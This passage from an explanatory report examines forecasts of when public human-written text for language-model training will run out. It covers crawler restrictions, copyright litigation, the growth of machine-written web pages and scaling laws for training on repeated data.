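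Uncertainty about the stock explains only part of the range from 2026 to 2032. If the stock were 100 trillion tokens, the bottom of the estimated range, demand would reach it in late 2026. If it were 1,000 trillion, demand would reach it in mid-2029. With the central estimate of the stock, demand would have to grow by only about 1.6 times a year for the date to be as late as 2032.

Overtraining brings the date forward. At five times the compute-optimal ratio, a developer needs √5, or about 2.2, times as much text. Demand for text grows by about that much in a year, so Villalobos and colleagues move the date from 2028 to 2027. At 100 times the ratio, the developer needs ten times as much text, and they put the date at 2025. They chose these two cases by modelling a developer maximising profit from a fixed compute budget that covers both training and use. The most profitable ratio ranged from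 close to compute-optimal to around 100 times higher, depending on how customer demand responds to price and quality.

### After the crossing

The scaling law implies something more gradual than *Fortune*'s description of the revised forecast as "a 2- to 8-year cliff" (Fortune, 2024). A developer with a fixed stock of text can still lower the size penalty by building a larger model, which Villalobos and colleagues call undertraining.

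Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, 300 trillion tokens give a data penalty of about 0.010, and a compute-optimal model has a size penalty of about 0.011. Enlarging the model without adding text can reduce only the size penalty, so even an infinitely large model would cut the loss above the floor only roughly in half. If fresh text were unlimited, getting the same improvement by scaling the model and the text together would take about 56 times more compute. The paper's own calculation puts the limit at up to two orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling.

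Getting most of that benefit without new text requires a much larger model. The researchers estimate that this would take 100 to 1,000 times more compute and would sustain progress for another three to six years, at a declining rate, before a plateau. All of these estimates depend on a formula that DeepMind fitted to training runs of at most 500 billion tokens, hundreds of times smaller than the stock of public text, so the size of the remaining gain is very uncertain.

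### Why the date hardly depends on the stock

Dating the crossing takes one line of algebra. If demand starts at D₀ and multiplies by g each year, and the stock starts at S₀ and multiplies by s each year, they meet after

t = ln(S₀/D₀) ÷ ln(g/s) years.

With the figures above, t = ln(30) ÷ ln(2.4/1.05) = 3.40 ÷ 0.83 = 4.1 years. The next table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row, which changes two.

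| Assumption | Years from the start of 2024 | Crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Central case: 300 trillion tokens, demand grows 2.4 times a year | 4.1 | early 2028 |
| Stock one third as large (100 trillion) | 2.8 | late 2026 |
| Stock 3 times larger (900 trillion) | 5.4 | mid-2029 |
| Stock 10 times larger (3,000 trillion) | 6.9 | late 2030 |
| Demand grows 3.7 times a year | 2.7 | late 2026 |
| Demand grows 2.7 times a year | 3.6 | mid-2027 |
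| Demand grows half as fast (1.55 times a year) | 8.7 | late 2032 |
| Demand grows half as fast and stock is 10 times larger | 14.7 | late 2038 |

"Half as fast" means that demand takes 19 months to double instead of nine and a half.

Large errors in counting web pages have a limited effect on the forecast, because the crossing date depends on the logarithm of the stock. Each tenfold increase in the stock delays the crossing by 2.8 years. A new filter that doubled the usable share of the web would delay it by ten months. Even the top of Epoch AI's 2024 range for all media, 20 quadrillion tokens' worth of text, images, video and audio by 2030, is 67 times the central stock and would delay the crossing by about five years.

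Halving the yearly growth factor of demand more than doubles the time until public text runs out, and Epoch AI's own estimates disagree more about this factor than about any other number. The 2022 paper found that language training sets doubled every 15.8 months, which is growth of 1.7 times a year. The 2024 revision used 2.4, *AI in 2030* gives 2.7, and Epoch AI's page on trends in dataset size gives 3.7. Demand would overtake the stock in 2031 at the lowest of these rates and in 2026 at the highest, a wider gap than a tenfold change in the stock produces.

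Recent hardware figures make the slow case plausible. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the largest training runs grew only that fast, demand for text would grow √2.5, or 1.58, times a year under the square-root rule, almost exactly the rate in the half-speed row. But training runs can outgrow the supply of chips for a while, since *AI in 2030* estimates that a single frontier run uses only about 2.5% of the installed total. Anthropic's spending on compute is also growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI, though much of that goes to serving customers and running experiments.

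Another reason for slower growth is that developers are shifting compute towards reinforcement learning, which uses little human writing. *AI in 2030* cites DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason through problems, for which tens of millions of tokens of human-written material led to trillions of tokens of model-written training data. If developers put most of their additional compute into this kind of training, demand for public text could flatten well before the stock runs out.

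### What changed between 2022 and 2024

The first forecast was much more pessimistic about good text. Its figures were in words, which the table converts to tokens at 0.8 words per token.

| | 2022 forecast | 2024 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Indexed web, before filtering | 280 trillion tokens | 510 trillion tokens |
| Common Crawl, before filtering | 120 trillion tokens | 130 trillion tokens |
| Text good enough to train on | 11 trillion tokens | 300 trillion effective tokens |
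| Growth of training sets | 1.7 times a year | 2.4 times a year |
| Median date for using up good text | 2024 | 2028 |

The estimates of the raw web's size differ by less than a factor of two, but the estimates of how much of it counts as good have changed much more. In 2022 the team looked at the mix of sources in well-known training sets, in which books, scientific papers and code made up between 30% and 50% of the text. They estimated how many words of each existed in digital form: 0.6 to 1.8 trillion in books, 0.6 to 1 trillion in papers and 0.3 to 4.2 trillion in code. They then scaled up the total to include the other sources, which gave about 9 trillion words, or 11 trillion tokens. Under this method, a shortage of books limits the whole dataset because the amount of web text has to stay in proportion to them.

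Villalobos and colleagues raised their estimate of good text fivefold after the 2023 study behind RefinedWeb found that carefully filtered web pages can produce better models than curated collections. They raised it by another factor of two to five because of evidence that models can train on the same text several times. The effective stock ended up nearly 30 times larger, yet the median date for running out moved by only about four years. With the old growth rate of 1.7, it would have moved to 2031, but they had also raised their estimate of growth.

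Developers reached the limit forecast in 2022 almost exactly on schedule. The median dates were early and mid-2024, depending on the projection, and in April 2024 Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens, more than the 11 trillion of good text that the first forecast had allowed for. Training sets kept growing because the limit reflected how developers put them together at the time. Training sets could also outgrow the 300 trillion figure if filters improve again, although their exponential growth limits how much time that would add.

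The 2022 paper also estimated when developers would exhaust web text of any quality. Extending the trend gave a median of 2032, and the compute projection gave 2040. The paper used five models of the stock, ranging from Common Crawl to a calculation of all the speech that people digitally record. The combined estimate ran from 69 trillion to 71,000 trillion words. The researchers thought a single well-funded company could probably gather about 100 trillion words, and that reaching the top of the range would require recording private messages and calls across the world.

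In *Will we run out of ML data?*, a summary of the same work, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at about 20%, based on a poll of some Epoch AI staff. In the 2024 paper, Villalobos and colleagues expect new techniques to get developers past the limit on public text.

### Recent training sets against the forecast

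Some developers publish the size of their training sets, and Epoch AI collects the figures. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) republishes this collection. It counts unique data points, which for language models are usually tokens, each counted once. The last column below gives the value of the forecast's trend line at each release date. The trend line is at 10 trillion tokens at the start of 2024 and grows by a factor of 2.4 a year.

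| Model | Developer | Released | Training set (trillion tokens) | Trend line (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 15 | 23 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | April 2025 | 30 | 31 |
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei | April 2025 | 13 | 31 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 | 31 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 16 | 38 |
| GLM 4.5 | Zhipu AI | August 2025 | 23 | 40 |

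The forecast held up well through the spring of 2025. Llama 4 and Qwen3 used close to the projected amount of data, though Llama 4 also trained on images and video, so not all of its 30 trillion tokens were text. The other models in the table used between 40% and 65% of the projected amount. Training sets grew 26-fold from Chinchilla in March 2022 to Qwen3 three years later, or about 2.9-fold a year.

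The largest entry in the collection by far is the 150 trillion tokens that Epoch AI lists for gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Epoch AI lists 23 trillion for a smaller model released the same day. OpenAI published neither number, and the larger one appears to have been calculated from training compute. The model uses about 5.1 billion of its parameters on each token, and 6 × 5.1 billion × 150 trillion comes to 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the 4.9 × 10^24 that Epoch AI lists for its training. If it was calculated this way, the figure counts every token the model processed, including repeats and any text written by other models, so it is poor evidence that anybody has assembled 150 trillion unique tokens of human writing.

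By December 2026 the trend line had reached about 130 trillion tokens, but there is little public information to compare it with. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their training sets. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), a guide for researchers, gives a typical range of 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens. *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes a model with 69 billion parameters pretrained on 5 trillion tokens, but this was a test of a new network design, so it is weak evidence of what a leading lab would use.

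Compute gives an indirect estimate. The forecast reaches 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028, which implies a largest run of about 2 × 10^27 FLOP in early 2026. Anthropic gave a limit of 10^26 FLOP for most of its 2026 Claude models, a twentieth of that. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many were well below the limit and that outsiders tend to overestimate the compute, as 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The limit doesn't cover all of Anthropic's models, so a few runs may have been larger, and other labs may use more compute.

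A model trained with relatively little compute may still have been trained on a lot of text. The estimate of 18 trillion tokens for 10^26 FLOP assumes the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. At the ratio Meta used for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, 214 tokens per parameter, the same compute would process 60 trillion tokens, and a mixture-of-experts model could process even more. A leading lab could therefore have been far below the trend line in 2026 or only somewhat below it.

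A rough update can start from those two figures at the end of 2026, with an effective stock of about 345 trillion tokens. If demand grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, it reaches the stock in early 2029 starting from 60 trillion tokens, or in mid-2030 starting from 18 trillion. If it grows by a factor of 1.55 a year, the dates are 2031 and 2034. The disclosed evidence therefore makes the later half of the original interval more likely, and a date beyond 2032 is plausible if pretraining compute grows no faster than the supply of chips.

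## Is the public web becoming harder to use for training?

The forecast of when public text will run out counts text on the web even if its owners don't want AI developers to use it. Since 2023, many owners have told developers not to run crawlers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, on their sites, and some have sued. People are also posting less on some of the sites that developers value, and machines write a growing share of new pages.

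### Robots.txt and the 2024 audit

A website states its rules for crawlers in a text file called robots.txt, which sits at a fixed address on the site. The file names crawlers and lists the parts of the site that each should leave alone. OpenAI collects training data with a crawler called GPTBot, Anthropic with ClaudeBot and Common Crawl with CCBot. Google introduced the name Google-Extended so that a site could refuse AI training and still appear in Google's search results. The convention dates from the mid-1990s and helped to stop crawlers from overloading servers. The file can't block a crawler, so whoever runs the crawler decides whether to obey it.

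In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) at the Data Provenance Initiative measured how quickly websites changed their robots.txt files and terms of service after ChatGPT appeared. They took the 2,000 sites that contributed the most tokens to each of three open training sets made from Common Crawl (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma), which gave 3,950 different sites. They also chose 10,000 sites at random from the 10 million that appear in all three sets. For each site, they retrieved monthly copies of the robots.txt file and terms of service from the Internet Archive, covering January 2016 to April 2024.

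A token counted as restricted if its site barred the crawler of at least one of these organisations from every page: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive.

| Share of tokens restricted by robots.txt | 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens in the three training sets | about 1% | 5–7% |
| Tokens from the largest sites | under 3% | 20–33% |
| Tokens from news sites among the largest | 3% | nearly 45% |

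Restrictions jumped right after OpenAI and Google published the user-agent names that sites could block. Longpre and colleagues projected that by April 2025 sites would restrict another 2 to 4% of all tokens and another 7 to 11% of tokens from the largest sites.

Terms of service were much stricter. Around half of the tokens in each training set came from sites whose terms forbid crawling or AI use in some form. These estimates are rough because they use a random sample to represent millions of small sites. For RefinedWeb, the estimate is 53%, give or take 30 percentage points.

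The definition of a restricted token overstates the loss to most developers, because it includes tokens from sites that blocked only OpenAI. Among the largest sites in C4, OpenAI's crawlers were barred from 25.9% of tokens, Anthropic's and Common Crawl's from 13.3%, Google's AI crawler from 9.8% and Meta's from 4.1%. Some of this difference reflects how well site owners knew each company. About 4.5% of sites blocked two crawler names that Anthropic does not recognise as its own but not ClaudeBot, the company's actual crawler.

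### Blocking since the audit

News publishers have continued to block AI crawlers. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, collected robots.txt files from about 3,300 reputable news sites and 670 sites known for misinformation. They found that 60% of the reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9% of the misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites doing so was 23% in September 2023. A developer that obeys robots.txt therefore loses access to careful reporting much faster than to fabricated stories.

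*AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) reviews earlier measurements, including a study by Liu and colleagues that tracked the robots.txt files of popular sites over time. Liu and colleagues found that rules about AI crawlers surged and then grew more slowly, while a small but rising number of sites explicitly invited the crawlers in. Sites that want chatbots to recommend their products have a reason to invite them.

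Site owners also have stronger tools than they had in 2024. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects about a fifth of all websites, can recognise many crawlers and refuse to send them a page. In July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. It has also created an extra line for robots.txt that lets owners state separate preferences for search, AI answers and training without listing every crawler by name. *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) describes a system, still in closed testing, that answers a crawler's request with a price. It also describes an academic publisher that lets AI research products look things up in some of its books but does not allow training on them.

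### Copyright in the American courts

A developer who ignores robots.txt may still be liable for copying. American law permits some copying without permission as "fair use", and judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, especially whether it turns the work into something new; the kind of work; how much of it the user copied; and the effect on the market for the original. Developers rely mostly on the first factor and copyright owners on the fourth.

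Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled for developers within days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup decided that training Claude on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) calls this "a somewhat nuanced path". He rejected the authors' complaint that Claude would produce competing books, comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well.

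Judge Vince Chhabria took the opposite view of competition in *Kadrey v. Meta*. He thought that a flood of machine-written books could ruin the market for human ones even if none of them copied a sentence, an argument known as market dilution, and that training without permission would therefore often be illegal. Meta won because the authors brought no real evidence of such harm. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*, each ruling rested on the facts before that judge. A month before the rulings, the US Copyright Office had concluded that some training would qualify as fair use and some would not.

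Anthropic settled the piracy claims in *Bartz* for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval in July 2026, by which time authors or publishers had claimed 91% of the books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) describes it as the largest known settlement of a US copyright case and reports that the judge rejected objections that it was too small. For a book of 125,000 tokens, $3,000 is about $24,000 per million tokens. A trillion tokens of books would cost $24 billion, so no developer could build a training set at that price. However, the settlement compensates owners for past piracy and does not set a price for future training.

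The start-up Ross lost on fair use in September 2026, in the first American appeal ruling on AI training, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross wanted to build a search engine that would answer plain-language legal questions with passages from judgments. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a question and four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor took many of the questions from headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in each judgment, written by editors at Thomson Reuters' legal database, Westlaw. The trial court found that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes.

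In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for a three-judge panel that Westlaw's headnotes were original enough for copyright. The panel found that Ross's use of them was not fair because it served a very similar purpose and Ross meant to compete directly with Westlaw. Montgomery-Reeves also noted that Ross's system was not generative, since it only returned passages from existing judgments.

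Both sides see wider consequences in the ruling. Madigan (2026) presents the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright to a sentence if there are only a few ways to express its idea. The ruling seems most dangerous for developers whose product replaces its source, such as a chatbot that people use instead of a newspaper. It matters much less for a model that learned grammar and general knowledge from the same pages.

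Judge Sidney Stein in New York is considering whether OpenAI and Microsoft made fair use of copyrighted work, in a dozen combined cases that include those of the Authors Guild and *The New York Times*. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide on fair use without a trial, and in November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. The US government supports OpenAI. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, takes neither side. It argues that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

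The publishers claim 10.8 million works. American law normally allows at least $750 in damages for each infringed work, so a defeat could cost more than $8 billion if the court counted every work separately. New cases keep arriving. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) counts eight in that month.

Even a developer who wanted to avoid copyrighted text would struggle to identify it. A California bill would make developers list the registered works they train on. In an article that Techdirt republished in June 2026, Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects that the Copyright Office has no machine-readable list to check against.

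### The European opt-out

Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has expressly reserved that right. For online material, the reservation must be machine-readable. Article 3 gives research organisations a broader right that owners cannot override.

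The EU's AI Act extended this rule to developers of general-purpose models. Since August 2025 they have needed a policy for finding and respecting reservations, and the Act's preamble applies this to any model sold in Europe, wherever it was trained. Signatories to the accompanying code of practice commit to following robots.txt. The file therefore carries more legal weight in Europe than in the United States, where Longpre and colleagues describe it as unenforceable.

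The mining exception has limits even when copyright owners haven't reserved their rights. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. It held that the models had memorised the lyrics and that the exception doesn't cover copies that remain inside a model. On that reasoning, a developer could mine a page lawfully and still infringe copyright if the finished model can reproduce it.

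### Buying and scanning books

Alsup's ruling left developers one clear way to enlarge the stock of text, which is to buy printed books and scan them. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books but later switched to buying millions of printed ones, many second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Alsup held that the scanning was fair use because each digital copy replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had paid for.

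A second-hand book costs a few dollars, hundreds of times less than the settlement paid for each pirated one, but the supply of books is limited. Google estimated in 2010 that about 130 million different books existed. At 125,000 tokens each, they would contain about 16 trillion tokens, roughly a sixth of the estimated 100 trillion unique tokens of usable web text. The millions of books Anthropic bought would contain perhaps one trillion. Books may be more useful per token than web pages because they are edited and many have never been online. Even so, scanning every book in the world would delay the date at which text runs out by only about two months.

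### Fewer questions, more machine-written pages

Chatbots also change what people write in public. Model developers value Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, because its pages pair problems with solutions that other programmers have voted on. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares it with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had little access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then weak. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to these sites. Experienced users cut back about as much as beginners, and the quality of posts, judged by votes, did not change noticeably, so the site lost good answers as well as trivial ones.

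When programmers ask chatbots instead of posting on Stack Overflow, the public web loses little text. The Pile, an open training set from 2020, holds about 35 gigabytes of text from Stack Overflow and its sister sites, or some nine billion tokens, which is less than a hundredth of one percent of the usable web. The loss matters more for subjects that change. An archive from 2020 can't explain software released in 2025, and when a programmer solves a problem with a chatbot, the solution usually isn't posted where a crawler could collect it.

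New pages keep appearing, but people write fewer of them. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. They used a detector to score how much of the text a model wrote or edited. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. Many pages in any snapshot are years old, and the share was 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Commercial sites contain far more machine-written text than official ones.

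| Snapshots from | .com | .org | .edu | .gov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2022 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| First half of 2024 | 3.8% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| First half of 2026 | 9.4% | 4.6% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of them presumably written by humans, so roughly one of the ten percentage points in the July figure may be error. A second, commercial detector agreed with it on 96% of pages, but most pages are plainly human and any two detectors would agree on those. The 35% figure is less reliable, since only 10 to 15% of pages carry a date. But Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, the methods page for the same study, cites Dolezal and colleagues, who used the Internet Archive and also found that 35% of newly published websites contained AI-written or AI-assisted text.

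Among articles alone, the AI-written share is higher but has stopped rising. The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026) reports a count by Graphite, a marketing firm, of articles of at least 100 words. Models wrote 36% of new articles a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% a year after that, and the share has stayed near half since January 2025. The article suggests a commercial reason: search engines favour human writing, and people wrote 86% of the articles that appeared in Google's results. Developers who want only human text now have to run AI-text detectors on every new crawl, but not on text from before late 2022.

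### How much the losses matter

The table uses the forecast's own formula to show how far each of these changes would move the central date of early 2028 if the other assumptions stay the same.

| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Developers lose 7% of the stock, the most that robots.txt restricted in any of the three training sets | 1 month earlier |
| They discard 10%, the share of pages with signs of AI authorship | 1.5 months earlier |
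| Human-written text stops growing altogether from 2024 | 3 months earlier |
| They lose a third, as if small sites blocked crawlers as often as the largest | 6 months earlier |
| They lose half, as if every restrictive term of service held | 10 months earlier |

Even the worst-case loss would have a smaller effect than plausible errors in estimates of demand growth. Better filtering could also make up much of the loss. A filter that raised the usable share of web text from 20% to 21.5% would make up for the 7% that robots.txt restricted.

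Much of the restricted text is still available in older copies. Every token that Longpre and colleagues counted was already in a training set that anyone could download, and one of those sets, C4, comes from a crawl in April 2019. A rule that a site adds to robots.txt in 2024 doesn't delete copies from 2019, and Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008. Legal action can remove existing copies, as when Anthropic's settlement required it to destroy its pirated files. But for ordinary web pages, the restrictions mostly limit the supply of new text.

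Robots.txt files also restrict only the crawlers that comply with them. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* summarises an experiment in which Kim and colleagues set up their own servers, recorded which bots fetched and obeyed robots.txt, and found that compliance varied by type of bot. Publishers have accused several AI companies of ignoring the files. Longpre and colleagues could not confirm this, and suggest that the companies may obey them when collecting training data but not when fetching a page to answer a user's question. Universities and small developers have fewer options because they often depend on Common Crawl. Sites that blocked any of the other crawlers in the audit also blocked Common Crawl's 83% of the time.

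Token counts understate how much crawler restrictions change the mix of training text. News and periodicals make up half of the 2,000 largest sites in the training sets but only 5% of randomly chosen sites, and the largest sites restrict crawlers about eight times as often as the random ones. A developer who obeys these restrictions therefore keeps most of the volume, but the remaining text is older overall and has a larger share of shop pages and company websites and a smaller share of journalism.

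How much the loss of web data harms a model depends on what people use the model for. Longpre and colleagues compared the largest sites in C4 with a sample of ChatGPT conversations. Nearly 40% of the sites' tokens came from news sites, but fewer than 1% of the conversations were about news or current affairs. Over 30% asked for stories, role-play or other creative writing, which was rare on the sites. The users came through a site for programmers and may not be typical. News text could also help a model answer questions that aren't about news.

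## How much more can be learned by reading the same text again?

A developer who runs short of new text can train on the old text again. Villalobos and colleagues account for this in their forecast with a multiplier of 3 to 5, which moves the central date from late 2026 to early 2028. The multiplier comes from a 2023 scaling law. Later experiments showed that this law leaves out overfitting, the main danger of repetition.

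### Overfitting

A model overfits when it improves on its training text by memorising details that don't help with other text. Suppose a web page gives a bakery's opening hours. On the first pass, the model mostly learns how people write such notices, which helps on other pages. By the tenth pass, it has little left to learn about notices, but it can still lower its training loss by memorising that this bakery closes at 4:30 on Wednesdays. A model that has stored many such details gives them too much probability in similar sentences elsewhere, so its loss on held-out text rises while its loss on the training text keeps falling.

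In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text for more and more epochs. The held-out loss fell at first and then rose. Larger models did not solve the problem, since a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million even when each was trained for its best number of epochs.

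Larger models also overfit sooner. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of eight sizes on the same billion unique tokens. The model with 127 million parameters did best when trained for about 15 epochs, and the one with 2 billion did best with fewer than four. At 32 epochs, the models with 1 billion and 2 billion parameters were worse than models of the same size trained on the text only once.

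### Effective data

A team led by Niklas Muennighoff proposed the 2023 law after training models of up to 9 billion parameters on as many as 900 billion tokens, counting repeats. It keeps the form of the Chinchilla law but replaces the number of training tokens with "effective data", the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful. As Lovelace and colleagues explain, the formula makes each extra epoch worth a little less than the one before:

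effective data = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))).

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of extra epochs after the first. R* is a fitted constant that sets how quickly repeats lose their value, and Muennighoff's team put it at 15.4.

For four epochs, R is 3. The exponential is e^(−3/15.4) = 0.823, so the effective data are U × (1 + 15.4 × 0.177), or 3.73 U. Four readings of a trillion tokens are worth 3.73 trillion fresh ones. The second epoch is worth 97% of a fresh one, the third 91% and the fourth 85%. This matches the team's main experimental finding that, at a fixed compute budget, training for up to four epochs gave nearly the same loss as training on fresh text.

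As R grows, the exponential shrinks to zero and the effective data approaches a ceiling of U × (1 + R*), or 16.4 U. From this work, Villalobos and colleagues took a range of 3 to 15 for the most that repetition can multiply the data. They lowered the upper end to 5 because getting close to the ceiling wastes so much compute. By the formula, a developer needs between five and six epochs to reach 5 U and about 38 to reach 15 U.

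The ceiling is much less certain than the value of the first few repeats. Lovelace and colleagues fitted the same formula and got an R* of 7.8 on their own runs and 23.8 on the 2023 team's runs. The ceiling is therefore 8.8 U on the first set and 24.8 U on the second, but four epochs are worth almost the same on both, 3.5 U and 3.8 U.

A more serious flaw in the formula is that its predicted loss can never rise, however often the model reads the text, because effective data can only increase with R. Kim and colleagues point out that the 2023 team knew of this discrepancy with actual runs and removed most of the overfitted ones before fitting the law. Such runs are common. In Chai and Xiong's main experiment, about a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text.

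### A penalty for repetition

Lovelace and colleagues at Cornell replaced the ceiling with a cost. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. They first fitted the Chinchilla law to the runs that read the text once. Then they used it to predict the repeated runs as if every repeated token were new. The real losses were higher, and the difference measured the damage from repetition. The simplest formula that described this damage has one new constant, P:

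L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U.

Repeated tokens count in full in the data penalty, so reading the text again still helps. The last term works against that benefit by adding to the predicted loss. It is zero when R is zero, so the formula reduces to the Chinchilla law. It grows with R because every extra epoch gives the model another chance to memorise the text. It also grows with N/U, the number of parameters per unique token, because a larger model can memorise more and a smaller corpus has less to memorise. P measures how prone a training recipe is to overfitting, and was 0.023 for the standard recipe.

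With the Cornell team's constants, a model with 250 million parameters that reads 200 million tokens eight times has a data penalty of 0.58, down from 1.41 after one epoch. The seven extra epochs add an overfitting penalty of 0.023 × 7 × 1.25, or 0.20, which is much smaller than the drop in the data penalty. The formula puts the lowest loss for this model at about eight epochs. For a model with a billion parameters, each extra epoch adds four times as much overfitting penalty, and the lowest loss is at about three epochs.

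This formula explained 95% of the variation in loss among the runs that repeated data, compared with 58% for the effective-data law. It also fitted the 2023 team's published runs better than that team's own law did. A fuller version with four fitted constants explained more than 99%. In that version the penalty grows as R^1.68, so each additional epoch adds a larger penalty than the one before.

### A larger model or more epochs

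The laws differ most on how to spend extra compute when the corpus is fixed. Lovelace and colleagues tested this by training the model that was optimal under each law, given 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP. The penalties below come from their fuller formula, and the last column gives the measured loss.

| Law followed | Parameters | Epochs | Size penalty | Data penalty | Overfitting penalty | Predicted loss | Measured loss |
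|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as new text | 0.7 billion | 10 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 3.05 | 3.02 |
| Effective data | 0.95 billion | 7 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 2.98 | 2.96 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 2.91 | 2.88 |

The measured perplexities were 20.4, 19.3 and 17.7. The largest model also had the best average score on 19 language tasks, but the effective-data model's average was slightly worse than the Chinchilla model's.

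Doubling the compute from 10^19 to 2 × 10^19 FLOP made the models chosen by the two older laws worse. Their perplexities at the smaller budget were 19.0 and 18.7. The model chosen by the Cornell law improved from 18.5 to 17.7.

The reason follows from C = 6ND. With U and C fixed, a model that reads the text 1 + R times can have N = C/(6U(1 + R)) parameters. The simple penalty then becomes

P × C/(6U²) × R/(1 + R).

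The penalty for repetition grows in proportion to compute unless the developer reduces R. The benefit of repetition is limited to the data penalty of a single pass, which is 0.95 in this example. At ten times the budget, a second epoch would reduce the data penalty by 0.24 but add a repetition penalty of 1.5. Past some budget, a developer therefore does better by enlarging the model and reading the text fewer times.

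The exact form of the penalty still matters, because a formula can account for 95% of the variation in past runs and yet lead to a poor choice for the next one. In the example above, the simple formula would have put the best number of epochs at about seven, while the fuller version put it at three.

Muennighoff's team had instead advised training smaller models for more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues traced this advice to the constants for model size and data, which the team had fitted to DeepMind's runs rather than its own. Those constants explained 71% of the variation among the team's single-epoch runs, and refitting them to those runs raised this to 99%. With the refitted constants, the effective-data law also predicts that larger models and fewer epochs work better for a corpus of 25 billion tokens.

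### What one repeated token is worth

Chai and Xiong measured the value of repeated text more directly. For each model size, they trained on different amounts of fresh text to get a curve of loss against the amount of text. They used this curve, rather than a fitted law, to find how much fresh text would have matched a run on repeated text. A token in a second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. Later epochs lost value fastest when the model had little text for its size. With five training tokens per parameter, eight epochs were worth no more than one. With 300 tokens per parameter, repeated tokens were still worth about 0.65 of a fresh one on average.

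They also calculated the number of epochs at which the average repeated token is worth half a fresh one. It was four or five for models with up to 20 training tokens per parameter and about ten for models with 300. Model size hardly affected it.

Their estimate of the damage confirms the Cornell formula. The extra loss, compared with reading the same amount of fresh text, was

0.0203 × (R × N/U)^1.07 bits per byte.

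This is almost proportional to R × N/U, the same quantity that Lovelace and colleagues used. At about four bytes per token, 0.0203 bits per byte is a loss of 0.056 nats per token, more than twice the Cornell value of P. Part of the difference is probably because Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay, which reduces overfitting.

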